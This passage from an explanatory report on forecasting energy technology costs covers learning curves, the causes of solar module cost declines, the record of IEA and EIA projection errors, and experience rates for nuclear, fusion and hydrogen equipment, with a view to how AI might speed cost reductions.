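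Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied this method to solar, wind, batteries and the machines that make hydrogen from water. They simulated many ways costs could change along each of three deployment paths up to 2070. The world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050 on the fastest path and around 2070 on a slower one, while fossil fuels continue to dominate on the third. On the fastest path, the 95 percent range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. They estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that this path would cost less overall than continuing with fossil fuels.

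Those ranges describe what happens to cost if deployment follows a given path, and Way and colleagues say they do not forecast deployment. A claim that AI will make batteries much cheaper by 2035 also needs a forecast of how fast factories and installations can grow, which a later section covers. Way and colleagues also warn that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and that only a select group has improved steadily. The method works for that group, but a forecaster needs other reasons to believe that a new technology will join it.

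### What made solar modules cheaper

Neither law explains why cost falls, yet the effect of AI depends on the causes. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked them out for solar by starting from an equation for what a module costs to make:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × share of modules that work)

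Plant costs are electricity, labour, maintenance and depreciation. These costs are about 46 percent lower per module in a factory ten times larger. Kavlak and colleagues put values for 1980, 2001 and 2012 into the equation and calculated how much each variable contributed to the change in cost.

The variables multiply one another, so changing them one at a time would give answers that depend on the order of the changes. The authors therefore took the logarithm of the ratio by which each variable had changed and multiplied it by an average of the costs that variable affects. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the total change in cost. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001. The logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49, and the costs that efficiency affects averaged about $12 per watt, so efficiency accounts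 for about $6 of the $25 fall, or 24 percent.

They then grouped the variables by the kind of activity behind them. They counted a change as R&D if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning-by-doing if it came gradually from routine production. Scale covers larger plants and bulk buying. Adding up the variables in each group gives these shares of the fall in cost:

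| | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 to $4.08 | $4.08 to $1.08 | $29.07 to $1.08 |
| R&D, public and private | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other, including cheaper silicon before 2001 | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Because the last column is in dollars, it mostly reflects the period before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall occurred. After 2001, cost fell faster in percentage terms, by about 12 percent a year compared with 9 before, and scale mattered much more.

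Whether scale overtook R&D is less certain. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* calls scale the largest factor in the later years, while Kavlak and colleagues write only that it approached R&D in importance. The answer depends on how to credit the savings in materials other than silicon, which they split equally between the two. If all of those savings are credited to R&D, R&D leads by about 50 percent to 39, and if all are credited to scale, scale leads by about 54 to 35.

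They also estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60 percent of the total decline. That figure includes scale, learning-by-doing and half of R&D, assuming that companies did half the research and did it because the market was growing. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that this approach leaves out the chance meetings of people and events without which solar would probably still be expensive. The criticism is fair if the shares are read as a recipe, since knowing where the savings came from isn't enough to tell what would have happened otherwise.

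The shares give a rough sense of how much faster research alone could cut costs. If AI had doubled the contribution of R&D between 2001 and 2012 and changed nothing else, cost would have fallen about 1.4 times as fast, halving every 4 years instead of every 5.7. Doubling R&D's contribution in the earlier period would have made cost fall about 1.6 times as fast. Both are high estimates of AI's effect, because R&D here includes experimental production lines, which are harder to speed up with software than calculations are.

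### Three places AI could enter

Under Wright's law, AI could lower future costs by raising the experience rate, making production grow faster, or causing a one-off fall in cost. A higher experience rate means manufacturers save more with each doubling of cumulative production, for example because software traces defects to their causes sooner. Production could grow faster if factories are built more quickly or demand jumps. A one-off fall might come from a new battery recipe that replaces an expensive metal, after which costs decline at the old rate.

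The effects differ a good deal in size. Cost halves after 1/*b* doublings of cumulative production, which is 3.1 doublings at a 20 percent learning rate and 2.4 at 25 percent. The table starts from a $100 product with a 20 percent learning rate and cumulative production that doubles every three years.

| Case | Years until cost halves | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
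| No change | 9.3 | $69 | $23 |
| Experience rate rises to 25 percent | 7.2 | $62 | $15 |
| Production doubles every 18 months | 4.7 | $48 | $5 |
| One-off fall of 20 percent at the start | 6.3 | $55 | $18 |

Faster production appears to reduce cost by far the most, but the projected $5 is unrealistic. Doubling every 18 months for 20 years multiplies cumulative production by about 10,000, compared with about 100 in the unchanged case, and few products have a market that large. If the market can absorb only the hundredfold increase, faster production brings cost to $23 in 10 years instead of 20, and then the gains nearly stop. A higher experience rate lowers the cost reached by the time the market is full, while faster production only fills the market sooner.

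A one-off 20 percent fall in cost equals the fall from exactly one doubling, or three years of ordinary progress, and the technology keeps that three-year lead. For about the first ten years, this reduces cost more than the higher experience rate does, but after that the higher rate reduces it more. Someone forecasting whether AI will make batteries cheap by 2032 should therefore focus more on the chance of a single good discovery than on the experience rate, while someone forecasting for 2050 should do the reverse.

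It would take a long time to tell from prices which of these had happened. After five years, the higher experience rate makes the product about 10 percent cheaper than it would have been, but if prices are as volatile as those of solar modules, an ordinary five-year forecast can easily be off by half in either direction. The battery test in the first section requires a larger jump, from 15 to 25 percent, and holds metal prices fixed. If metal prices were not held fixed, noise as large as solar's would hide even that jump.

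### Misreading the record

Prices are easiest to observe, but learning acts on cost. A price also includes the seller's margin, which can grow during a shortage and disappear during a glut. In the sources that Kavlak and colleagues collected, the average price of a solar module fell 5.5-fold, from about $4.40 per watt in 2001 to $0.80 in 2012, while the average cost fell 3.8-fold, from $4.08 to $1.08. If the cost record gave an experience rate of 20 percent, the price record would give about 25 percent for the same factories over the same years. This five-point difference is as large as the AI effect in the table above, and it could come entirely from shrinking margins.

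The choice of start year can also distort a forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the average yearly change depends only on the first and last costs, because the costs in between cancel out. A forecaster who starts at the top of a price spike, such as the one during the silicon shortage of 2005 to 2008, will find a steep decline afterwards regardless of how much manufacturing improved. Someone looking for an effect of AI on battery costs could easily make this mistake by starting when lithium was expensive.

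Starting the count of production too late also distorts the experience rate. Suppose an industry made 90 units before its records began, and recorded cumulative production then grew from 10 units to 110 while cost fell by 20 percent. The true total went from 100 to 200, which is one doubling, so the rate is 20 percent. The recorded totals give almost three and a half doublings and a rate of about 6 percent. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing early production from the growth rate of later output, a correction they describe as largely untested.

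Wright's law also lets cost fall towards zero, which no product made of materials can do. If $30 of a $100 product is material whose cost never changes, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the rest by 20 percent, the product costs $53 after five doublings instead of $33. This minimum cost, or floor, is hard to estimate. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors that energy modellers had assumed, and their own forecasts use no floor. Materials were a poor guide to the floor in solar because manufacturers learned to use less of them. The cost of materials other than silicon fell from $9.17 per watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2012.

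Baumgärtner and Farmer do arrive at a cost floor for wind, of about $35 per megawatt-hour, but they derive it from the historical record. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. A floor based on a component's own cost history seems much safer than one based on a modeller's sense of what is possible. AI would have to reduce those other costs to lower the floor, since a better turbine design would not affect them.

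The hardest problem is that the link between production and cost may not be causal. Lafond and colleagues find an exponent for milk that implies an experience rate of 83 percent, meaning that cost falls by 83 percent each time production doubles. That is implausible as a causal effect. Milk output grew by less than 1 percent a year while farming improved for other reasons, and fitting the curve attributes all of the improvement to the small growth in output. Causation can also run from cost to production, because cheaper products sell more.

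For a forecast about AI, this matters most where AI is expected to lower cost by speeding up production. A forecaster who doubts that production causes all of the decline can attribute only part of it to production. Suppose that in the example above, half of the yearly fall in cost comes from production and the other half would have happened anyway as time passed. If production then doubles every 18 months instead of every three years, cost halves in 6.2 years, compared with 9.3 years at the slower pace and 4.7 years if Wright's law explains the whole decline.

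## How far past energy forecasts missed, and in which direction

A learning curve provides a trend and a formula for how far costs might stray from it. Most published energy forecasts come from an agency's model of the whole energy system or from specialists' judgement, and no formula predicts their errors. Researchers have measured those errors by comparing past projections with what happened. Solar power projections were far too low for most of two decades, those for nuclear power and carbon capture were too high, and those for total energy demand were about right.

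### The solar record

Each year the IEA publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, a set of scenarios for energy supply and demand over the following decades. Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology plotted the solar figures from 13 editions over 16 years against actual installations. He concluded that the IEA had assumed in every edition since 2002 that the solar industry "would hardly grow or even contract", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017).

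The chart shows how much capacity the world adds each year, so a flat line means that it keeps adding the same amount. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected almost no further growth in annual installations. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, installations fell to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, more than six times the amount projected for 2035.

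Modest errors in a growth rate become large errors in the total. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by an average of 38 percent. Over ten years, growth of 19 percent a year multiplies capacity by 5.7 and growth of 38 percent multiplies it by 25, so a forecaster who predicts half the true rate of 38 percent predicts less than a quarter of the capacity. The environmental group Greenpeace, which had good reason to favour solar, also projected too little in its scenarios of 2007 to 2010, so hostility to the technology can't fully explain the low forecasts.

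Cost projections were wrong in the same direction. Way and colleagues compared projections from the large models that inform climate policy with actual costs between 2010 and 2020. The models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year, but costs fell by about 15 percent a year. A $100 panel would cost $77 after ten years at the projected rate and $20 at the actual rate.

Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland reviewed every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while its projections of solar and wind were much too low. Total demand has grown along an almost straight line, which is easy to extend, so an agency's accuracy on total demand is little reason to trust its figures for one fast-growing technology.

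Even the IEA's most ambitious scenario, its 2022 path to net-zero emissions by 2050, had solar installations peaking in 2040 at 657 gigawatts a year, only about a tenth more than the world installed in 2024. Lopez and colleagues also object that the scenario has far too little solar in 2050, since their own model has about four times as much. Both 2050 figures are projections, so nobody can yet tell which is closer.

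### Why the solar projections were low

Koomey infers from the IEA's scenarios that its modellers treated policy as the main reason anyone installs solar panels. On that assumption, annual installations would stop growing once governments stopped adding support. But this conflicts with the learning curve. The world had about 500 gigawatts of solar by the end of 2018, and adding 100 gigawatts a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,500, or 2.3 doublings. At the historical experience rate of 20 to 25 percent per doubling, panels would then cost 40 to 49 percent less, which would probably lead people to install more each year.

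Modellers also built in limits on how much solar or wind power a grid could take. Around 1999, Koomey and colleagues found three separate sets of these limits in the US government's energy model. The limits held back wind power even in scenarios with a high carbon tax. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model has similar limits but has not shown it, and notes that they would not explain why growth stops in a projection's first year.

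Outdated cost figures are another likely cause. *Clean technology cost projections* warns that many projections are still too pessimistic about solar and batteries, and that old cost figures distort the models that use them. Creutzig adds that modellers were too optimistic about solar's competitors and in some cases did not foresee that those technologies would become more expensive. Modellers also tended to represent climate policy as a single carbon price, which left out the subsidies that paid for much of the early growth.

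These errors reinforce one another. Most such models calculate the cheapest mix of technologies. If solar starts out too expensive in the model, the mix includes little of it, so its modeled cost hardly falls and later mixes also include little of it.

### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The usual defence of the IEA is that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario in 2018, for example, assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. Pielke (2025) stresses in *Hits and Misses* that a scenario is a plausible sequence of events under stated conditions, not a prediction that those conditions will hold.

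The scenarios respond to policy. After the United States removed tax credits for wind and solar, the IEA's 2025 scenario based on stated policies projected 30 percent less American renewable capacity in 2035 than the previous year's, according to IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* (2025). If a future government restored the credits and capacity exceeded the projection, the modellers could fairly say that the policies they had assumed were no longer in place.

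But the defence covers only part of the solar record. Koomey's objection applies even if policy stays constant, because falling costs alone should have raised installations. The IEA also publishes market reports that it does call forecasts. Its *Global solar PV market set for spectacular growth over next 5 years* (2019) forecast that the world would add 1,200 gigawatts of renewable capacity of all kinds between 2019 and 2024. Solar installations in 2024 alone were about half of that. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* argues that the agency's earlier market forecasts were also too low, though PV Tech is a trade publication for the solar industry.

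A forecaster who uses a constant-policy scenario as the baseline without AI must either predict policy changes or widen the range to allow for surprises. What batteries would cost in 2035 without AI depends partly on what governments do between now and then, which the scenario leaves out.

### Projections that were too high

Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, point out that forecasters underestimated how fast renewables would spread and improve but overestimated nuclear power and bioenergy with carbon capture (burning crops or wood for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground). Nuclear construction and carbon capture projects have also run over budget and behind schedule. Developers have cancelled many hydrogen and carbon capture projects, as a later section describes.

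Pielke notes that the IEA's 2006 to 2008 editions projected a massive increase in electricity from coal under the policies of the time. The agency had cut the projection substantially by 2010, and it made further deep cuts between 2020 and 2022.

Since 2010, nuclear generation has been below the level in every IEA normative scenario. These scenarios work backwards from a climate target to the energy system that would meet it. The shortfall is weak evidence of a forecasting error, because governments mostly did not adopt the policies in those scenarios. Solar's growth above its normative scenarios is stronger evidence, because solar grew faster than the IEA thought necessary even in a world with much stricter climate policy. Predictions such as Kahn and Wiener's about fast-breeder reactors are better evidence that people overestimate nuclear power.

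The direction of past errors therefore depends on the reference class. Crews would have to assemble a fusion plant on site, so it has more in common with a nuclear reactor than with a solar panel. Supporters of a new fusion design who cite solar to argue that experts always underestimate hardware are using the less similar technology. The next section covers why some technologies get cheaper much faster than others.

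### Experts against trend lines

When a technology has little past data, forecasters may have to rely on experts. Meng, Way and colleagues tested how well this works in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They gathered cost data on 32 energy technologies, but only six had both an observed 2019 cost and earlier expert forecasts to compare.

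For these six they forecast the 2019 cost from several starting years, each at most ten years earlier. Some forecasts came from expert elicitations and the others from four statistical models based on Wright's law or the time-based law.

The models did better than the experts on both tests Meng and colleagues applied. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But for five of the six technologies, both the expert and model forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs.

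Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in those years, so even a trend that accurately described the past was too slow. They don't claim that models beat experts in general, because they tested only a few, related technologies. The same government support could have lowered the cost of several at once.

The record for wind power supports that caution. The cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by roughly 30 percent between 2014 and 2019. Specialists surveyed in 2015 had expected a much smaller drop, even in the low-cost case they gave only a 10 percent chance. But a learning curve fitted to the earlier record would have missed by about as much, because costs fell two to four times as fast per doubling as they had before.

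The pattern is surprising because experts' fields depend on funding, which gives them a reason to be too optimistic. Trancik and colleagues contrast this expected bias with a "pessimism hypothesis", under which specialists dwell on the obstacles they know about and overlook possible improvements. People may also be bad at imagining how small yearly gains add up. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested to Quartz that there may be a social reason, since experts who predict an 80 percent fall in ten years risk being "laughed out of the room". None of these explanations has strong evidence yet, and Trancik and colleagues call for more data to test them. Elicitations also ask experts to assume a given level of funding, so some of their apparent pessimism may reflect funding or policy they were not asked to assume.

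The experts' overconfidence is better established than their pessimism. They missed more often than the models, and gave narrower ranges in most of the forecasts for 2030 that Meng and colleagues compared. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes pairing engineers with people who understand markets and policy, and having them revise their forecasts in turn. In a pilot study, forecasters who first read briefing papers on the economic, social and political factors that affect a technology gave wider ranges than those who read nothing. Given the record, wider ranges are probably an improvement, but only the outcomes can show whether they are wide enough.

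Another remedy is to ask experts about a technology's design instead of its cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) ask specialists how complex a component's design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. They then convert the answers into an experience rate using older technologies with similar features. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with the actual costs. The outcomes were already known, however, so the test may overstate the method's accuracy.

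### Error bands from past misses

A forecaster can also keep the original projection and build a range around it from the errors of earlier projections. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) did this for the *Annual Energy Outlook* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). It compared the main projections in the 1982 to 2016 editions with the actual values for 18 quantities, including fuel prices, oil production and electricity sales.

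They calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon, then drew a normal distribution with that standard deviation around the newest projection. For most quantities, the error is the projection divided by the outcome, minus one. For prices, they used the logarithm of the ratio, since a price can end up at five times its projection but can't fall more than 100 percent below it.

The table applies their figures to a projection of 100 made ten years ahead. A standard deviation of 0.725 in logarithms means a typical gas price projection was off by a factor of about two.

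| US quantity | Standard deviation, 5 years ahead | Standard deviation, 10 years ahead | 95 percent range around 100, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 0.044 | 0.080 | 86 to 119 |
| Oil production | 0.136 | 0.144 | 78 to 139 |
| Coal price, constant dollars | 0.268 | 0.486 | 39 to 259 |
| Natural gas price, constant dollars | 0.586 | 0.725 | 24 to 414 |

Kaack and colleagues started with errors recorded up to 2002 and tested the method on the editions of 2003 to 2014, which they had not used to build it. A simple normal distribution based on past errors was the best of the four methods for 9 of the 18 quantities. It also described the uncertainty better than the EIA's own high and low scenarios for all 18.

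On average, the range between the highest and lowest of those scenarios contained only about 14 percent of the outcomes. The EIA publishes the scenarios to show how the projection changes when one assumption changes, and does not present them as probability ranges.

Kaack and colleagues also tested whether forecasters should move the centre of the range. If past projections of a quantity had usually been too high, they lowered the new one by the median past error. This made the projections worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. The correction can fail when errors change direction. The EIA's coal price projections were too high for many years and then too low for many years, so correcting for the first period would have made the projections in the second period worse.

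Using these numbers for a new technology would be a mistake. All 18 quantities describe an established energy system, and none is the cost of a product that factories have just begun to make. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and Kaack and colleagues warn that this is uncertain when both the energy system and the forecasting model keep changing.

### Widening a forecast and moving its centre

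Suppose a company forecasts that a new type of battery pack will cost $60 per kilowatt-hour in ten years. To put a range around that figure, a forecaster collects earlier ten-year cost forecasts for comparable products, made by a similar method, and divides each forecast by the cost that followed. The eight ratios below are invented for illustration:

0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5

A ratio of 2.0 means that the product cost half as much as forecast. The logarithms of the ratios average 0.28, so forecasts were typically 32 percent too high. The forecaster can keep the centre at $60 and only widen the range, or widen the range and also divide $60 by 1.32.

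| Method | Centre | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Widen only | $60 | $23 to $153 |
| Widen and move the centre | $45 | $20 to $103 |

The two rows use different measures of spread. If the centre stays at $60, the forecaster should measure how far the past errors were from zero, which gives 0.48 in logarithms. An ordinary standard deviation measures how far they were from their own average, which gives 0.42. Using the smaller figure without moving the centre would make the range too narrow. If every past forecast had been exactly 50 percent too high, for example, the standard deviation would be zero and the range would have no width. With only eight cases, both ranges in the table are probably still too narrow.

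Widening the forecast range should be the default because almost every study here found ranges that were too narrow. Shifting the central estimate needs more evidence. To test a shift, the forecaster can split the record in two, calculate a correction from the earlier forecasts, and check whether it would have improved the later ones. The IEA's solar projections easily pass this test, since a correction based on the 2000s editions would have improved the 2018 projections, but the EIA's coal price forecasts fail it.

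The number of independent cases also matters. Hoekstra's 13 editions all concern one technology and one boom, so they are much weaker evidence about batteries than 13 separate technologies would be. In the example, a forecaster who suspects that the eight forecasts all missed the same wave of subsidies could move the centre halfway, to about $52.

The past errors used to correct a forecast should also come from the same kind of forecast. It would be wrong to apply the bias in the IEA's solar scenarios to a learning curve, which already allows for falling costs. Trend models have missed in both directions. They were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues scored in 2019, but slightly too optimistic at long horizons in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. A forecaster who uses a trend model therefore has no general reason to shift its central estimate.

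Sometimes no comparable forecasts exist, as with commercial-scale fusion plants, which nobody has built yet. Trancik and colleagues argue that in some cases forecasters should say openly that they have no reliable range. They suggest that investors spread their money across all the options until more information arrives.

A forecaster who expects AI to make batteries cheaper needs to keep that effect separate from the correction for past errors. Otherwise they could easily lower the forecast twice, once because experts tend to be too cautious and again because AI will surprise the experts, when both adjustments rest on the same record of solar beating its projections. If the pack in the example ends up at $45, that will be well below the original $60, but exactly what the eight earlier forecasts suggested it would cost without AI.

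## Why some technologies get cheaper quickly and others do not

Modellers cannot measure the experience rate of a technology that has never been sold, so they borrow one from another technology. For example, Tobias Schmidt, who studies energy technology at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, told Roberts in the interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* that most cost projections for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air assume solar's rate of 20 to 25 percent. He said such a machine will never be as small or as mass-produced as a solar module.

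The forecast depends largely on the assumed learning rate. The table shows how many times cumulative production must double to halve each technology's cost, and how many times larger the total ever made would then be.

| Technology | Experience rate | Doublings to halve cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.7 | 6 times |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 | 9 times |
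| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 | 43 times |
| Nuclear fission | 2% | 34 | about 20 billion times |

The first three rates come from MIT Technology Review, as reported by RedState (2026), and the fission rate comes from the blog Live in the Future. At 2 percent, experience alone will not halve the cost of a reactor in practice. Even that rate may be too high, since American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them.

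### Unit size, complexity and customisation

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared the experience rates of energy technologies with their unit size, from devices that use a fraction of a watt to power stations of about a thousand megawatts. Technologies with smaller units tended to have higher experience rates, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation.

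Part of that relation could come from how people usually measure learning. A bigger turbine often costs less per megawatt even if its builders have learned nothing, and fitting a curve to total megawatts counts that saving as learning. Wilson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the savings from size removed, counting units instead of megawatts. Size still accounted for a third of the variation, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

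They attribute the pattern to repetition. A factory that finds a better way to cut silicon can use it on the next batch, while the designers of a large plant have to wait for the next order. Across the 350 electricity projects in the data, cost overruns tended to grow with project size for hydropower, nuclear and other thermal plants but to shrink for solar and wind farms, which crews assemble from many identical units.

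Large units can still get cheaper by getting larger. Bigger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. These savings end once plants reach the largest practical size, and a developer who shrinks a plant so that a factory can make it loses some of them.

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published experience rates and attributed the differences to two other traits, design complexity and the need for customisation. Complexity depends on the number of parts and how tightly they interact. Schmidt's test is to change one part and ask how many others have to change with it. A phone still works with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine may fall apart if only its blades are lengthened. Customisation is how much redesign each site or customer requires.

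| Trait | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design complexity | Solar module, LED light | Car, wind turbine | Nuclear plant, combined-cycle gas plant |
| Need for customisation | Solar module | Rooftop solar system | Insulating an existing building |

Technologies that score low on both traits have the highest learning rates, and those that score high on either are in the slowest group. Schmidt says the grid can distinguish a learning rate of 10 or 12 percent from one of 20 or 25 percent, but probably not 12 from 15. He also thinks a high learning rate requires a fairly complicated manufacturing process. A solar module is a simple object, but making it takes hundreds of steps, each of which can be improved. A stone axe is just as simple but takes about five steps to make.

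The traits can change as a technology matures. Early wind turbines differed from place to place, but manufacturers later settled on standard platforms with small adjustments, such as blade coatings for deserts or cold climates. Malhotra warns against imposing a standard before anyone knows the best design, because the standard can block a better one.

The traits also overlap. Wilson and colleagues found that cheaper, smaller products for homes and transport had far fewer parts than expensive ones. A forecaster who lowers a rate because a plant is large, and again because it is complex, may be counting the same disadvantage twice. It is safer to find past technologies that match on all three traits and use the range of their rates.

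### Why American reactors became more expensive

Nuclear power is the obvious comparison for anything large, complex and built on site. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) collected the construction costs, excluding interest, of 107 American reactors. Cost per kilowatt more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity, an experience rate of −115 percent.

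That average could have hidden savings within individual designs, so they looked separately at the four standard designs of which the industry had built more than 8 gigawatts. An international guideline recommends assuming savings of 6 percent per doubling beyond that point. Costs instead rose for all four. The first plant built was the cheapest for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth. Plants that share a reactor model can differ in other ways, which may explain some of the increase.

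Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one Westinghouse reactor model into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. The total rose even though the reactor design stayed the same, and 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as head-office engineering, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The causes listed in a government cost database of the time were new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, work that crews had to redo, and low morale.

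Site labour also became less productive. Interviews with workers suggested that they got nothing done in 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools or materials were missing, work areas were crowded, or crews from different trades obstructed each other. At Vogtle and VC Summer, the two most recent American projects in the study, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Both projects used prefabricated modules that should have saved time on site, but the modules still needed welding, piping, cabling and inspection there.

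Improving the design also raised costs. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor uses natural air flow to cool itself in an emergency, so its operators have less to do. To let the air through, engineers had to separate the steel and concrete layers of the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. The steel shell then had to stand on its own, so it had to be five times thicker. This was the largest single reason the building's direct cost rose between 1987 and 2017. Direct interference from safety inspection and supervision accounts for about 30 percent of the increase since 1976, so regulation explains much of the increase but not most of it.

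Researchers disagree about how much of this record is inherent in reactors. Malhotra told Roberts that France and South Korea, which had continuous national programmes, achieved some savings, though much smaller ones than solar. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found lower costs when a single French firm kept building the same model, but most of the studies they review found rising costs. Independently verified figures from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Each country also has its own safety rules and approvals, so experience in one helps little in another. Treating the American record as typical of all reactors is probably too pessimistic, but there is little evidence that reactors follow the 6 percent guideline.

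### The estimate for fusion

In *Nature Energy*, Lingxi Tang, Schmidt and other colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) applied the three traits to magnetic fusion, which confines hot fuel with powerful magnets, and laser fusion, which compresses it. According to Live in the Future, they used the innovation literature to link the traits to the measured rates of existing technologies, and also interviewed experts.

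The experts expected fusion plants to be large, like other power stations that run on heat. They thought the plants would need more customisation than solar panels but less than fission reactors, mainly because the safety rules should be simpler. They disagreed little about complexity, and some rated fusion above the top of the scale. Tang and colleagues derived an experience rate of 2 to 8 percent from these scores, whereas earlier projections often assumed 8 to 20 percent, according to *Costly Fusion, Measuring Breakthroughs, Sunlight on Demand, and UAPs* in Sabine's Newsletter.

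The gap is large over a long build-out. Suppose the first plant costs $100 and the total number built doubles ten times, to just over a thousand plants of the same size. The cost per plant falls to $82 if each doubling cuts it by 2 percent, $43 at 8 percent and $11 at 20 percent. Tang told IET, an engineering institution, that the paper is the first to give an evidence-backed range for fusion.

Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, objected that the researchers have no connection to fusion and never spoke to industry leaders, according to C3 Newsmag's *Zap Energy*. The study interviewed fusion experts, which seems to contradict him unless those experts came from outside the companies. Mumgaard also has a commercial interest in selling a plant. Still, company engineers may know things about their designs that outsiders don't, such as how many parts a factory could make in series.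 Anthony Pancotti, a co-founder of the fusion company Helion, also rejected the findings. Helion's machine works in pulses and does not need the fuel to ignite, so it fits neither of the study's two designs very well, and the study's range may not apply to it.

A stronger objection is that the study's estimate for fusion may depend too much on fission. If experts say that fusion is more complex than anything on the scale, the study has to extrapolate from the most complex technologies with a record, and fission has a heavy weight among those. Fission's record reflects the politics of reactor safety as well as its engineering, so fusion's rate could be higher than its complexity suggests if it faces simpler safety rules. But the interviews already allowed for simpler rules, and the range still ended at 8 percent. None of these replies provides evidence that fusion would get cheaper as batteries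 have, which the 20 percent assumption needs.

### Parts that learn at different rates

Fusion developers could argue more convincingly that a plant is not a single product. Some of its parts, such as magnets, might be made in factories and get cheaper quickly even if the building around them does not. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins show how to forecast such a mixture, using the machines that split water to make hydrogen. They divide a project into the stack, where the splitting happens, the supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks, and the engineering and construction. They assume a learning rate of 20 percent for the stack, which is small and factory-made, and 10 percent for the other two, which make up most of the cost. Neither rate was measured on these machines, though 20 percent is typical of mass-produced goods.

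The parts of a project that get cheaper slowly come to make up most of its total cost. Suppose the stack accounts for $30 of a $100 project, everything else accounts for $70, and both go through five doublings. The table starts with Atouife and Jenkins's two rates, then raises each in turn.

| Case | Stack | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $30 | $70 | $100 |
| 20% for the stack, 10% for the rest | $10 | $41 | $51 |
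| Stack rate rises to 30% | $5 | $41 | $46 |
| Rate for the rest rises to 15% | $10 | $31 | $41 |

Raising the stack's rate by ten points saves half as much as raising the other rate by five. The project's overall rate also falls over time, from 13 percent towards 10, as the stack shrinks to a small share of the cost. A forecast that extended the early rate would therefore be too optimistic.

The parts may also get cheaper through experience gained in different places. Stack manufacturers can gain experience from sales worldwide, but permits and construction crews are mostly local. Rooftop solar is evidence for this, since its non-equipment costs remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. Atouife and Jenkins calculate that in 2030 the non-stack costs of an American project would differ by about $215 per kilowatt depending on whether builders learn from projects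 worldwide or only from American ones.

Cost forecasts also depend on which earlier production counts. The world has about 24 gigawatts of stacks, almost all of an older alkaline type, and only about 1 gigawatt of a newer type that uses a membrane. If experience with both types lowers the newer one's cost, halving that cost takes about $60 billion of spending on stacks. If only the newer type's own production counts, the starting total is much smaller and doubles quickly, so halving the cost takes about $3 billion. Similarly, a forecaster who counts a new battery chemistry as a new product will expect many cheap doublings at the start, while one who counts it as another lithium-ion battery will expect very few. The difference can easily exceed any plausible effect of AI, so forecasters should decide which production to count before estimating that effect.

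### Which traits AI could change

None of these studies measured AI's effect on an experience rate, so how AI might change the three traits is conjecture. They do show each kind of work's share of the cost, which limits how much AI could save.

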